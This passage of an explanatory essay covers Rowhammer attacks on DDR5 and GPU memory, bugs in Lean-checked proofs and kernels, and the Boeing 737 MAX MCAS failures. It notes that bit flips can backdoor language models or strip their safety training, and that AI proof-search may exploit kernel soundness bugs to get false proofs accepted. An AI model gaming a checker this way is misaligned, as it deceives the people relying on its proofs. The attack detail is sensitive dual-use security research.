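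All 15 modules came from one manufacturer, SK Hynix, and Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* notes that the researchers used only one AMD platform. The result therefore can't show how common the vulnerability is in DDR5 memory in general. The error correction (ECC) built into DDR5 chips did not stop the attack. According to SecurityWeek, tripling the refresh rate stopped it but made the test system 8.4% slower.

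Meyer and colleagues conclude that future memory needs a counter for every row. Kim and colleagues considered this in 2014 but judged it too expensive. The memory industry has since standardised it as per-row activation counting, or PRAC. When a row's count gets too high, the chip can signal the memory controller to pause while the chip refreshes the neighbouring rows. Decoys no longer work because every row has its own counter. The defence still assumes that the chip acts before the count reaches the level at which bits actually flip.

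Current DDR5 systems lack this protection, PRAC, according to Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*, a post about the Phoenix work. The Hacker News (2025) reports the researchers' warning that memory already in use can't be updated and will stay vulnerable for years.

Defences can also create new leaks. *Not so Refreshing* presents side-channel attacks on graphics cards. The attacks exploit refresh management, a feature that gives memory extra time to protect rows at risk.

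### Attacks on graphics cards

Graphics processors, or GPUs, do most of the computation for AI models and have their own memory, usually GDDR or HBM. GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate graphics card. It produced eight bit flips, all on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory. It produced none on an A100, which uses HBM, or on an RTX 3080.

In April 2026, three attacks went beyond damaging data on the graphics card and took control of the whole computer. Two of them, GeForge and Hu, Brown and colleagues' *GDDRHammer*, were developed independently and came out on the same day. Both corrupted the GPU's own page tables, which gave the attackers access to the computer's main memory as well. According to press coverage quoted in Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), both attacks require the IOMMU to be off, which is the default setting. The IOMMU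 is a hardware unit that restricts which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can reach.

The third attack came a day later and works even with the IOMMU on. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) first took control of the GPU's page tables. NVIDIA's driver, the kernel software that operates the card, shares some memory with the card and relies on the data there being valid. By corrupting this data, they made the driver write outside its proper memory, as in a buffer overflow, and gained full control of the computer. The IOMMU did not stop the attack because the card wrote only to memory it had permission to write to.

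Placing the page tables was difficult because NVIDIA's driver normally puts them far from users' data and creates a new region for them only when the old one is full. Filling a region in the obvious way would have taken about 256 gigabytes of GPU memory, far more than the card has. The researchers reduced this to 1 gigabyte and used a timing side channel to detect when the driver created a new region. They also read secret keys from an NVIDIA encryption library and stole the weights of a language model.

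All three April attacks needed ECC to be off. ECC is optional on these cards, and turning it on slows them by up to 10% and uses about 6% of their memory. Two cloud providers that the GPUBreach team checked had it off by default. NVIDIA recommended turning it on as the main defence.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defeated that defence too. Earlier GPU attacks had spent most of their time on decoy rows. Attempts to spend more reads on the real targets failed because the GPU merges repeated reads of a row into one. The researchers prevented this merging by spreading the reads over different groups of threads. They also found that the memory's tracker intervenes only about once every 72 refresh intervals, so they could hammer intensively between interventions.

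| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000 | ECC during the attack | IOMMU | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Off | Not involved | Damaged AI models |
| GeForge | 18 | Off | Off | Control of the computer |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Off | On | Control of the computer |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Off | Off | Control of the computer |
| GPUThor | 114,488 (with ECC off) | On | On | GPU crashes and increased privileges |

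With so many flips, some fell close enough together that the code could not correct them. On the A6000 with ECC on, GPUThor caused about one detectable but uncorrectable error an hour, each of which made the card unusable until someone reset it. An attacker can do more with these errors than crash the card, because the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop running programs after it detects an error, and in that time the attacker's program can use the corrupted data. ECC does detect double errors, as promised, but NVIDIA's customers also needed the GPU to stop before any program used the corrupted data.

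### One bit in a neural network

A neural network's weights are the numbers it learns in training. GPUHammer targeted networks that store each weight in 16-bit floating point, which has one sign bit s, five exponent bits that form a number E, and ten fraction bits that form a number F. For ordinary values, the weight is

(−1)^s × 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024).

For a weight of 0.5, s and F are 0 and E is 14, since 2^(14 − 15) = 0.5. The effect of flipping a bit depends on the bit's position.

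| Bit that flips | Stored bits (sign, exponent, fraction) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01110 0000000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01110 0000000001 | About 0.5005 |
| Seventh fraction bit from the right | 0 01110 0001000000 | 0.53125 |
| Top exponent bit | 0 11110 0000000000 | 32,768 |

Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to E, which multiplies the weight by 65,536. The network multiplies its intermediate results by this weight, so a very large value spreads through the later layers and dominates all the others.

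Lin and colleagues tried this on five well-known image-recognition networks. For each flip they made 50 attempts, moving the network in memory so that a different weight was hit each time, and reported the worst damage. Before the flips, the networks correctly labelled an average of 71.26% of test images. One flip in a top exponent bit reduced this to 0.08%, about what random guessing would achieve with 1,000 possible labels. Eight attempts were enough to remove, on average, more than 99% of the original accuracy. A flip in the seventh fraction bit reduced accuracy only to 71.24%.

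The attack required ECC to be off and the attacker to share the GPU with the victim. The victim also had to use a memory manager that immediately reuses memory another program has just released, which let the attacker choose where the weights went. Networks with 32-bit weights were not seriously damaged because none of the eight flips fell on their top exponent bit. The vulnerable bit positions are different in the shorter formats used for quantization.

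A total loss of accuracy is easy to notice, but GPUBreach made its cause harder to trace by changing one instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library instead of the model's weights. The change reduced accuracy from as much as 80% to zero in any model that used the altered code, and checking the weights would not reveal it. Other researchers have used bit flips to plant hidden behaviours in neural networks or make language models ignore their safety training.

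### How practical the attacks are

Sceptics point out that researchers have published dozens of Rowhammer attacks since 2014, while nobody seems to have caught a criminal using one. They argue that the attack is very hard to carry out in practice. The attacker must already be running code on the machine, know how its addresses correspond to rows, find cells that flip, and get the victim's data into one of them. A mistake may crash the computer. Someone who can run code on a victim's machine can often find an easier way to take it over.

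The research partly supports them. Kamadan and colleagues had to examine each memory module separately, because vulnerable cells are in different places even in modules of the same model. Google acknowledges that attackers need to understand the target's memory system in depth. There also still seem to be no known victims. *Rowhammer*, a July 2026 review by Intel employees Cojocar and Leong, covers more than a decade of work on the problem, and every attack it mentions came from researchers. This is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary malware, since a single flipped bit can look like a natural memory error, but a widely used attack would probably have been discovered.

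An attacker can get the exact knowledge needed by studying the same model of processor or graphics card at home, and by running a program on the victim's machine that hammers its own memory to find the vulnerable cells. On the A6000, addresses in large blocks of memory correspond to the same rows each time a program runs, so the attacker doesn't have to map them again. An attacker who only wants to crash a GPU needs less precision, because almost any uncorrectable error is enough.

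Refusing to run strangers' code is good advice for a company's own server, but cloud companies rent out machines to run it, and web browsers run code from every site a user visits. Researchers demonstrated Rowhammer from JavaScript years ago. For most home users, stolen passwords and unpatched software are much greater dangers. A cloud company that rents out shared GPUs has more reason to worry, especially since GPUThor (2026) caused about 7,000 times as many bit flips per gigabyte on one card as GPUHammer (2025).

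### Who is responsible for the repair

Rowhammer is hard for the maker of any one layer to fix alone. Cojocar and Leong describe a split between memory makers, who know how their chips work inside, and processor makers, who can observe through their memory controllers which addresses a program uses.

A memory maker can build the whole defence into the chip, as with TRR. This requires no changes elsewhere, but computer makers can't check how well it works. A processor maker can instead have the memory controller detect hammering and refresh the neighbouring rows, as Intel did with pTRR. The controller then needs a correct map of which rows are adjacent, and the addresses it uses don't always match the physical order. Manufacturers often arrange rows in a different sequence and replace faulty ones with spares elsewhere on the chip. The controller may therefore refresh row 101 to protect it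 from row 100 when the row physically next to row 100 has a different address.

In 2014, Kim and colleagues asked manufacturers to publish how rows are arranged and suggested storing this information in a small memory that every module already has. In 2026, Intel was still running its own studies to find out the arrangement and working with manufacturers to get better information.

Newer defences divide the work between the memory controller and the chip. With refresh management, the controller gives the chip extra time and the chip selects which rows to refresh. With PRAC, the chip counts row activations and the controller must slow down when the chip signals it to. Both must support the feature, and the DDR5 standard makes PRAC optional. The standard also includes an optional test mode that lets others check whether the counters work. TRR had no such mode.

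For ECC, Intel has developed a version that transforms data with a secret key before storing it, so that attackers can't easily predict which flips will go undetected. Cojocar and Leong, who work for Intel, recommend combining several defences because any one of them may fail. Intel has an interest in sharing the responsibility, since it had treated ECC.fail as out of scope even though the code that made the wrong repairs was in its own processors. Intel first observed Rowhammer failures in 2012, but Cojocar and Leong say that memory for computer platforms has not historically been tested for Rowhammer resistance as standard. Intel now works with independent laboratories that test for it.

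Software developers have the least control, since they can't change the memory chip or see its physical layout. An operating system can keep different users' data in separate regions of memory with unused rows between them, but this requires knowing which rows are neighbours. Cloud companies can choose modules that have passed Rowhammer tests, turn on ECC, and avoid putting different customers' data in the same bank. NVIDIA's method of dividing some GPUs between customers already keeps their data in separate banks, which blocks GPUHammer's way of damaging another customer's model.

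## Machine-checked proofs: the lean-zip and Lean kernel bugs of 2026

Testing shows only that a program works on the inputs somebody tried, while a proof can cover every possible input. Long proofs often contain mistakes, so engineers and mathematicians increasingly write them in a formal language and have a program, called a proof assistant, check every step. Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Lean are well-known proof assistants.

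A machine-checked proof establishes that a formal statement follows from a short list of axioms. For software, the statement usually has the form "if these assumptions hold, the program meets this specification". Whether the program is safe in practice also depends on the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not itself check. A program written and proved correct in Lean relies on at least these parts:

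| Trusted part | What can happen if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Specification and assumptions | The proof is valid but concerns something other than what users need |
| Kernel: the part of the proof assistant that checks each step | It accepts a proof of a false statement |
| Compiler | The program that runs differs from the program in the proof |
| Runtime: support code that, for example, reserves memory for the program | A correct program crashes or overwrites memory |
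| Hardware | The processor leaks secrets, or a bit in memory flips |

The rest of the proof assistant, including any AI model that writes the proofs, can make mistakes without much harm, because the kernel rejects invalid steps. Lean's elaborator, which translates what people type into the kernel's language, is a partial exception, because a faulty one could give the kernel a valid proof of the wrong statement (Gunton, 2026, *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*).

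People worried most about the kernel, although it seemed the least likely part to fail. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) mentions bugs in the proof assistant only for completeness, because wrong specifications and wrong assumptions are much more common.

### KRACK: a step missing from the model

When a phone joins a WPA2-protected Wi-Fi network, it and the router exchange four messages to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues proved that this four-way handshake keeps the key secret and assures each side of the other's identity. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published the key reinstallation attack (KRACK), which could still decrypt the traffic.

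After receiving the third message, the phone installs the key, meaning it starts using the key, and sends the fourth message to confirm. If the fourth message is lost, the router resends the third, and many devices responded by installing the same key again, which also reset the counter that numbers each data packet. An attacker between the phone and the router could cause this by blocking the fourth message.

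Resetting the counter is dangerous because WPA2 uses the key and the counter to generate a stream of bits, k, and encrypts a message p as

c = p ⊕ k,

where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. If the counter repeats, two messages use the same k, which cancels out:

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂.

Suppose k is 1010 and the messages are 1100 and 0101. The attacker sees 0110 and 1111, and XORing them gives 1001. If the attacker guesses that the first message was 1100, they can recover the second by computing 1001 ⊕ 1100 = 0101.

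The 2005 theorem is still true because the attacker never learns the key. Its model left out key installation, so nobody could use it to study what happens when a device installs the same key twice. Software makers fixed the flaw by preventing devices from reinstalling a key they already use. Cas Cremers and colleagues later proved the repaired handshake secure in a more detailed model that includes key installation and the counters.

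### Proving the wrong statement

A formal statement can also differ from the sentence people use to describe it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number of 3 or more. Someone might state this in Lean for all natural numbers a, b and c. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so that statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but a working kernel will reject any proof of it.

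A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, made one deliberately with the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Karazoupis replaced the requirement that two primes add up to the target with the requirement that their sum minus the target equals 0. The primes 3 and 3 then pass for every even target from 6 upwards. For a target of 20, for example, Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as 0.

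Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true. When Karazoupis checked 999,998 targets with exact arithmetic, the pair was wrong for every target except 6.

Experts can usually spot such mistakes in a short statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of these groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a mistake in the list of groups would probably have made the theorem false.

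Sometimes the Lean code proves a different result from the one in the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but readers who see checked code with a paper could easily assume so.

Programmers have the same difficulty with specifications. Leftpad is a small function that adds characters to the left of a text until the text reaches a given length. Several people have proved versions of it correct, but Computer Things describes a Lean version that adds too few dashes to a Hebrew letter with several accent marks. The marks count towards the length even though they take up no extra space on screen. Users want text that lines up visually, which is much harder to specify, partly because it depends on the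 font.

### lean-zip: a verified program on an unverified runtime

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved much of it correct without human help. One of its main theorems covers any data smaller than 1 gigabyte (here 2³⁰ bytes) and any compression level:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

This is a strong guarantee against losing data, but it would hold even for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged. It also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, whereas an attacker would send a file that no compressor made.

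In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip with such files and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!). Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that evidence of verification would not lead the AI agent doing the testing to give up early. The agent, a version of Claude, ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. A fuzzer feeds a program many altered inputs and checks for crashes. The agent also wrote 48 files by hand, based on known flaws in zlib.

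After 105,823,818 runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found two bugs outside it.

One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads the headers of ZIP archives, which no theorems covered. A header gives the size of the compressed data, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking it against the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header listed a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore crashed the program. The standard unzip program checks the size first.

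The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, using the first 24 for its own bookkeeping. It stored the total as a 64-bit number. Such a number goes back to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1, like the eight-wire counter that goes back to 0 after 255. If a file claims the largest possible size,

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23,

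which wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes, fewer than the bookkeeping alone requires, and read as much of the file as it could into that space. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 released until then, and could affect any Lean program that lets an outsider choose how many bytes to read.

Programmers have made this mistake before. Computer Things describes informal proofs of binary search, a standard way to find an item in a sorted list, that assumed numbers can grow without limit. The proofs were valid under that assumption, but on a real machine, adding two large positions in a very long list could overflow.

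#### A short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

The compiler and runtime normally affect only how a proved program runs. They can also affect whether Lean accepts a proof, because the native_decide command checks a statement by running compiled code and accepting the result.

The security company Trail of Bits found a way to exploit this while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. As the company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains, Lean has a function that extracts part of a text. If a program used it to extract one byte at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original text. Lean could therefore prove both that the result was empty and that it was not. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the company used Lean to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

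Under the map α, the compiled step and the logical step gave different results. The kernel worked correctly. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and the list for this theorem included an extra entry for native_decide, so a reader who checked would have seen that the proof relied on the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the memory error within hours and the remaining disagreement within five days.

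### Proofs of False

The kernel has a soundness bug if it accepts a proof of something false. Researchers usually demonstrate one by proving False, a statement that is never true. Every other statement follows from False, so a proof of it can be used to prove anything.

Coq occasionally had soundness bugs because many features interacted in its kernel. Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel, and according to Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3 in its entire release history. In 2026, people began to find such bugs with AI. A search with Claude Opus 4.6 produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, the new name for Coq. Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers released a fix on 22 July, described in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*.

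#### The Collatz "disproof"

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that appeared to refute the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, or tripled and increased by 1 when odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

Lean's kernel accepted the refutation, which had no gaps and used no extra axioms. So did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust to check Lean proofs. On 28 July, Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of False and reported it. Leonardo de Moura (2026), the creator of Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* how both kernels failed.

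The error in Lean's kernel concerned nested inductive types, which are data types whose definitions refer to themselves inside a container. For example, a family tree can be defined as a person and a list of smaller family trees, one for each child. To check such a definition, the kernel replaces the container with a simplified version. Some containers have a parameter that their contents never use, and the kernel dropped this parameter from the simplified version before checking it. A proof could therefore use a meaningless expression as the parameter.

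nanoda did check the parameter, but an older version had an unrelated bug. It did not properly check expressions that take a field out of a record, such as a surname out of a customer record. It would accept an expression that tried to take a surname out of an invoice. Since Lean's kernel never looked at the parameter, Kumar's proof could contain exactly the kind of nonsense that nanoda accepted.

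nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before Gopinathan reported the one in Lean, but Kumar had used a slightly older copy. Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence, though the AI model may have seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both bugs came to light at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

De Moura's team published a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped search the kernel with an AI system specialised in security, and the search led to six more changes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* classifies three of them as fixes for definite soundness bugs.

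### What the bugs mean for existing proofs

These kernel bugs give little reason to doubt ordinary checked proofs. Exploiting the Collatz bug required a program that runs inside Lean and sends a specially built definition straight to the kernel. If a mathematician typed the same definition in the usual way, Lean would reject it before it reached the kernel. De Moura says attackers would need similar means to reach the bugs Selsam found.

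The underlying logic is also unaffected, because the bugs were programming errors in the kernel and correcting them did not require changing it. Werner and Carneiro had shown that the logic is free of contradiction if and only if the same is true of standard set theory plus the assumption that infinitely many "inaccessible" sizes of infinity exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) strengthened this result by showing that the two systems prove exactly the same statements in second-order arithmetic, which covers whole numbers and sets of them.

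The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends different checks for honest and malicious proof attempts. An attempt is honest if its author is trying to write a valid proof, even if it contains mistakes. For everyday work of this kind, the check marks in Lean's editor are enough. An attempt is malicious if its author is trying to mislead the user or exploit a bug, and the manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. An AI system that searches for anything Lean will accept may find a kernel bug even if nobody intended it to.

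For possibly malicious proofs, the manual recommends comparator, a tool that compares a proof with a trusted copy of the statement and rechecks it separately from the program that produced it. This was enough to block the bug Hulin found, which worked only if the malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel. The Collatz bug could still get through because the definition was faulty, so the kernel made the same mistake wherever it ran. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* therefore advised people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

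In the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) recommends that organisations recheck security-critical proofs with the repaired kernel. Brossard built a demonstration in which Lean accepted 0 = 1, and warns that an attacker could hide such an exploit in a package that other projects import. The advisory also quotes de Moura's prediction that more such bugs will appear, because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

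### More checkers or smaller kernels

Lean's developers responded mainly by adding more kernels. A single command can now recheck a project with the official kernel and four others (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel both written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that anything con-leche accepts is true in a model built from set theory, which rules out the kind of programming mistake behind the Collatz bug.

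con-leche can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library of about 2.5 million lines, in roughly 100 seconds. This is good evidence that the library's proofs did not depend on a bug in the official kernel.

con-leche still relies on Lean's compiler and runtime, where the lean-zip and Trail of Bits bugs were. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both languages in the same way to go unnoticed. Some circularity remains, since the official kernel checked con-leche's own proof.

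Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, doubts that extra checkers solve the problem. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he argues that Lean's kernel does too much. It has built-in rules for inductive types, including the nested ones that caused the Collatz bug. In Isabelle and related systems, the kernel implements only a few basic principles, and the developers construct recursive types and functions from them. This is laborious, but a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction, because the kernel checks the result like any other proof.

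Paulson also objects to storing complete proofs for other programs to recheck, which he compares to towing a spare car everywhere only for it to break down too. In a design that Robin Milner introduced in the 1970s, the programming language allows only the kernel's rules to create a theorem, so the system can discard each proof after checking it. Stored proofs take up a lot of memory, and Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected an error that the original kernel missed.

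Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the further bugs from Selsam's search. This shows that a second checker can stop an exploit that fools the first, although the AI system discovered the bugs. De Moura also defended stored proofs because they let a kernel run separately from untrusted code. He rejected the suggestion that Lean should restrict which programs can send definitions to the kernel, since an attacker could also alter Lean's memory or its compiled files.

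The Collatz case supports Paulson's view on the size of the kernel. Lean's developers seem to agree to some extent, as Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels for Lean. Paulson advises people who care most about soundness to use HOL Light or HOL4, but switching would take a lot of work for anyone who already depends on Mathlib. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs.

Extra kernels help most when their bugs are unrelated. Another of the four, lean4lean, had copied the official kernel's handling of inductive types and had the same Collatz bug. Even two kernels with unrelated bugs offer less protection against someone who can search for a proof that exploits both bugs than against accidental errors, much as error-correcting memory is less reliable against Rowhammer than against random faults.

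De Moura says the current way of using external kernels also does not scale to developments as large as Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has over 13 million lines, or another project, which has over 50 million.

### What verified cryptography leaves out

Cryptographers often verify their software because a small mistake can expose every message, but verification covers only the properties they chose to prove. SP1 Hypercube, for example, runs programs written for the RISC-V instruction set and produces a short cryptographic proof that each program ran correctly, which others can check without repeating the work. In October 2025, its maker, Succinct Labs, and the security company Nethermind announced Lean proofs for 62 RISC-V instructions and described them as verifying the "correctness of the entire core".

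The announcement also listed its assumptions. Some are standard, such as a correct Lean kernel and a faithful translation of the code into Lean. Others matter more for this system:

- the mechanism that connects the proofs for separate groups of instructions
- the consistency of memory from one step to the next
- the contents of certain lookup tables

Each theorem covers a single step of a single instruction and proves only that if SP1 accepts the step, the step follows the RISC-V specification. SP1 might still reject a legal step.

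Gunton describes a bug of this sort in SP1's handling of JALR, an instruction that adds two numbers and jumps to the resulting address. The specification requires the processor to set the last bit of the sum to 0 before jumping, but SP1 left this step out. If the sum is 1001, the program should jump to 1000. SP1 keeps 1001, which fails its check that the address is a multiple of 4, so it can't produce a proof.

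The theorem for JALR did not reveal the bug because it assumed that the sum is always a multiple of 4. According to a comment in the code, a newer version of SP1 could prove this assumption. A standard set of 64 tests for RISC-V processors found the bug. Compilers almost never produce jumps that violate the assumption, so Gunton thinks the practical effect may be limited.

SP1's theorems compare the results of computations and do not cover their running time or power use. Some verified encryption software addresses side channels, but not all of them. For example, the proof for HACL* covers timing leaks in its source code but not those that compilers add. Lau and colleagues' proof covers timing on one simple chip but not power consumption.

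### Whether proofs move flaws or reduce them

One interpretation of these cases is that a proof only moves flaws to the parts of a system that it leaves out or makes assumptions about. KRACK exploited a step that the model omitted, the lean-zip bugs were in an unverified parser and an unverified runtime, and an assumption hid SP1's bug. Attackers who know which parts of a system are verified can focus on the rest.

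But this pattern is also expected if proofs work. If verification removes the flaws inside the boundary, any that remain must be outside it. The overflow in Lean's runtime predates lean-zip, so the proofs did not create it or move it there. Gopinathan cites an earlier test of CompCert, a verified C compiler, in which Yang and colleagues found bugs in the unverified part but none in the verified optimisation steps.

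The 105 million fuzzing runs on lean-zip show that the combination of language and proofs is very robust, but not how much of this is due to the proofs. Lean is a memory-safe language, so a Lean program without any theorems would also have avoided most of the memory errors that the fuzzers looked for. Gopinathan did not run the same test on an unverified Lean program or on the original zlib.

The second interpretation, that proofs shrink the area engineers have to defend, fits better on balance. The benefit is largest when many programs share the same trusted parts. An overflow in Lean's runtime endangers every Lean program that uses the faulty function, but one fix protects them all. Verification can make a system less safe if people stop testing the parts it does not cover. In SP1, an ordinary test suite found a problem that the proofs' assumptions had excluded.

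## The Boeing 737 MAX: a control system missing from the pilots' picture

A detail missing from a simplified description can cause a disaster even when nobody is trying to exploit it. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea soon after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and on both a faulty sensor caused software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing's manuals for pilots did not describe MCAS.

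### What MCAS did

The MAX is an updated version of the 737 Next Generation, with larger engines in redesigned casings. Boeing found that these tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. US rules do not allow the controls to get lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall, in which the wing loses lift. MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the Lion Air crash by the KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, MCAS also made the MAX handle enough like the older model that pilots would need no simulator training.

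MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. In the original version, it followed these steps:

1. If the angle of attack is above a threshold, tilt the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5°.
2. If the angle falls far enough, move the stabiliser back.
3. If the pilots press the trim switches, which also move the stabiliser, stop and let them.
4. Five seconds after they release the switches, start again if the angle still seems too high.

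The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor was stuck on a high reading, every use of the switches led to another nose-down movement. Boeing assumed that pilots would undo each movement completely, but if they undid only part of it, the remainder accumulated. If MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5° each time and the pilots take back 1.5°, each cycle leaves it 1° closer to its nose-down limit of 4.2°.

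| Activation | Nose-down tilt after MCAS | After the pilots' correction |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5° | 1.0° |
| Second | 3.5° | 2.0° |
| Third | 4.2° (the limit) | 2.7° |

If pilots make only very brief corrections, two activations are enough to reach the limit. Pilots who never touched the switches would have faced only one movement, because using the switches reset MCAS.

### The manual and the training

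In discussions that began in March 2016, Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual and the list of differences that pilots study when moving from the older 737. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked automatically in the background and that pilots would not encounter it in normal operation. A US regulation also says that manuals must not include information about things outside the crew's control. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, agreed to the proposal.

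Leaving out a mechanism is reasonable if it never changes anything the user relies on, but MCAS changed how a basic control worked. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped any electrical nose-down movement of the stabiliser. MCAS had to push the nose down while a pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was active. A pilot who expected the MAX to behave like earlier 737s would therefore have wrongly expected pulling back to stop the stabiliser's movement.

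The documents also described a feature that did not work. The MAX was supposed to display a warning when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but Boeing had not enabled it correctly. Neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed the error before airlines began flying the aircraft.

The night before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely. The captain reported afterwards that the speed trim system was "running to the wrong direction". The speed trim system is an older automatic function that also moves the stabiliser, so the captain had attributed MCAS's behaviour to the most similar system he knew.

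### The safety assessment

Aircraft makers rate possible malfunctions as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which allowed it to happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit for a "hazardous" malfunction is once in 10 million.

The KNKT estimated that an angle-of-attack sensor had failed about once per million hours on the MAX. A single sensor was therefore reliable enough for a system whose malfunction was classed as major, but not for one whose malfunction was classed as hazardous. The estimate is rough because it counts only one failure. Boeing's records for all 737s list 25 false or real stall warnings around take-off in 240 million hours, or about one per 10 million hours, mostly from sensor failures. At that rate, a single sensor would have been borderline acceptable even for a malfunction classed as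 hazardous.

The "major" rating also meant that Boeing did not have to do a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out what happens if each part fails. The KNKT believes the analysis would have exposed the dependence on one sensor.

Boeing originally limited MCAS to 0.6° of stabiliser movement. Flight tests showed that MCAS needed more at low speeds, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5°. It reviewed the hazard rating but did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment. Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the change, but the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known.

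Boeing employees did part of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to properly assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the panel found "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees doing the certification work. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports that the panel also found Boeing had withheld key information from pilots and regulators.

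Investigators differ on what Boeing tested. The KNKT says that Boeing's simulator tests of an unwanted activation went only as far as 0.6°. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) says that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after the design change and kept the rating. Both agencies agree that Boeing simulated the stabiliser's movement without the sensor fault that would cause it, so the test pilots faced none of the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off.

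Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations but considered them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would correct each movement.

### The three-second assumption

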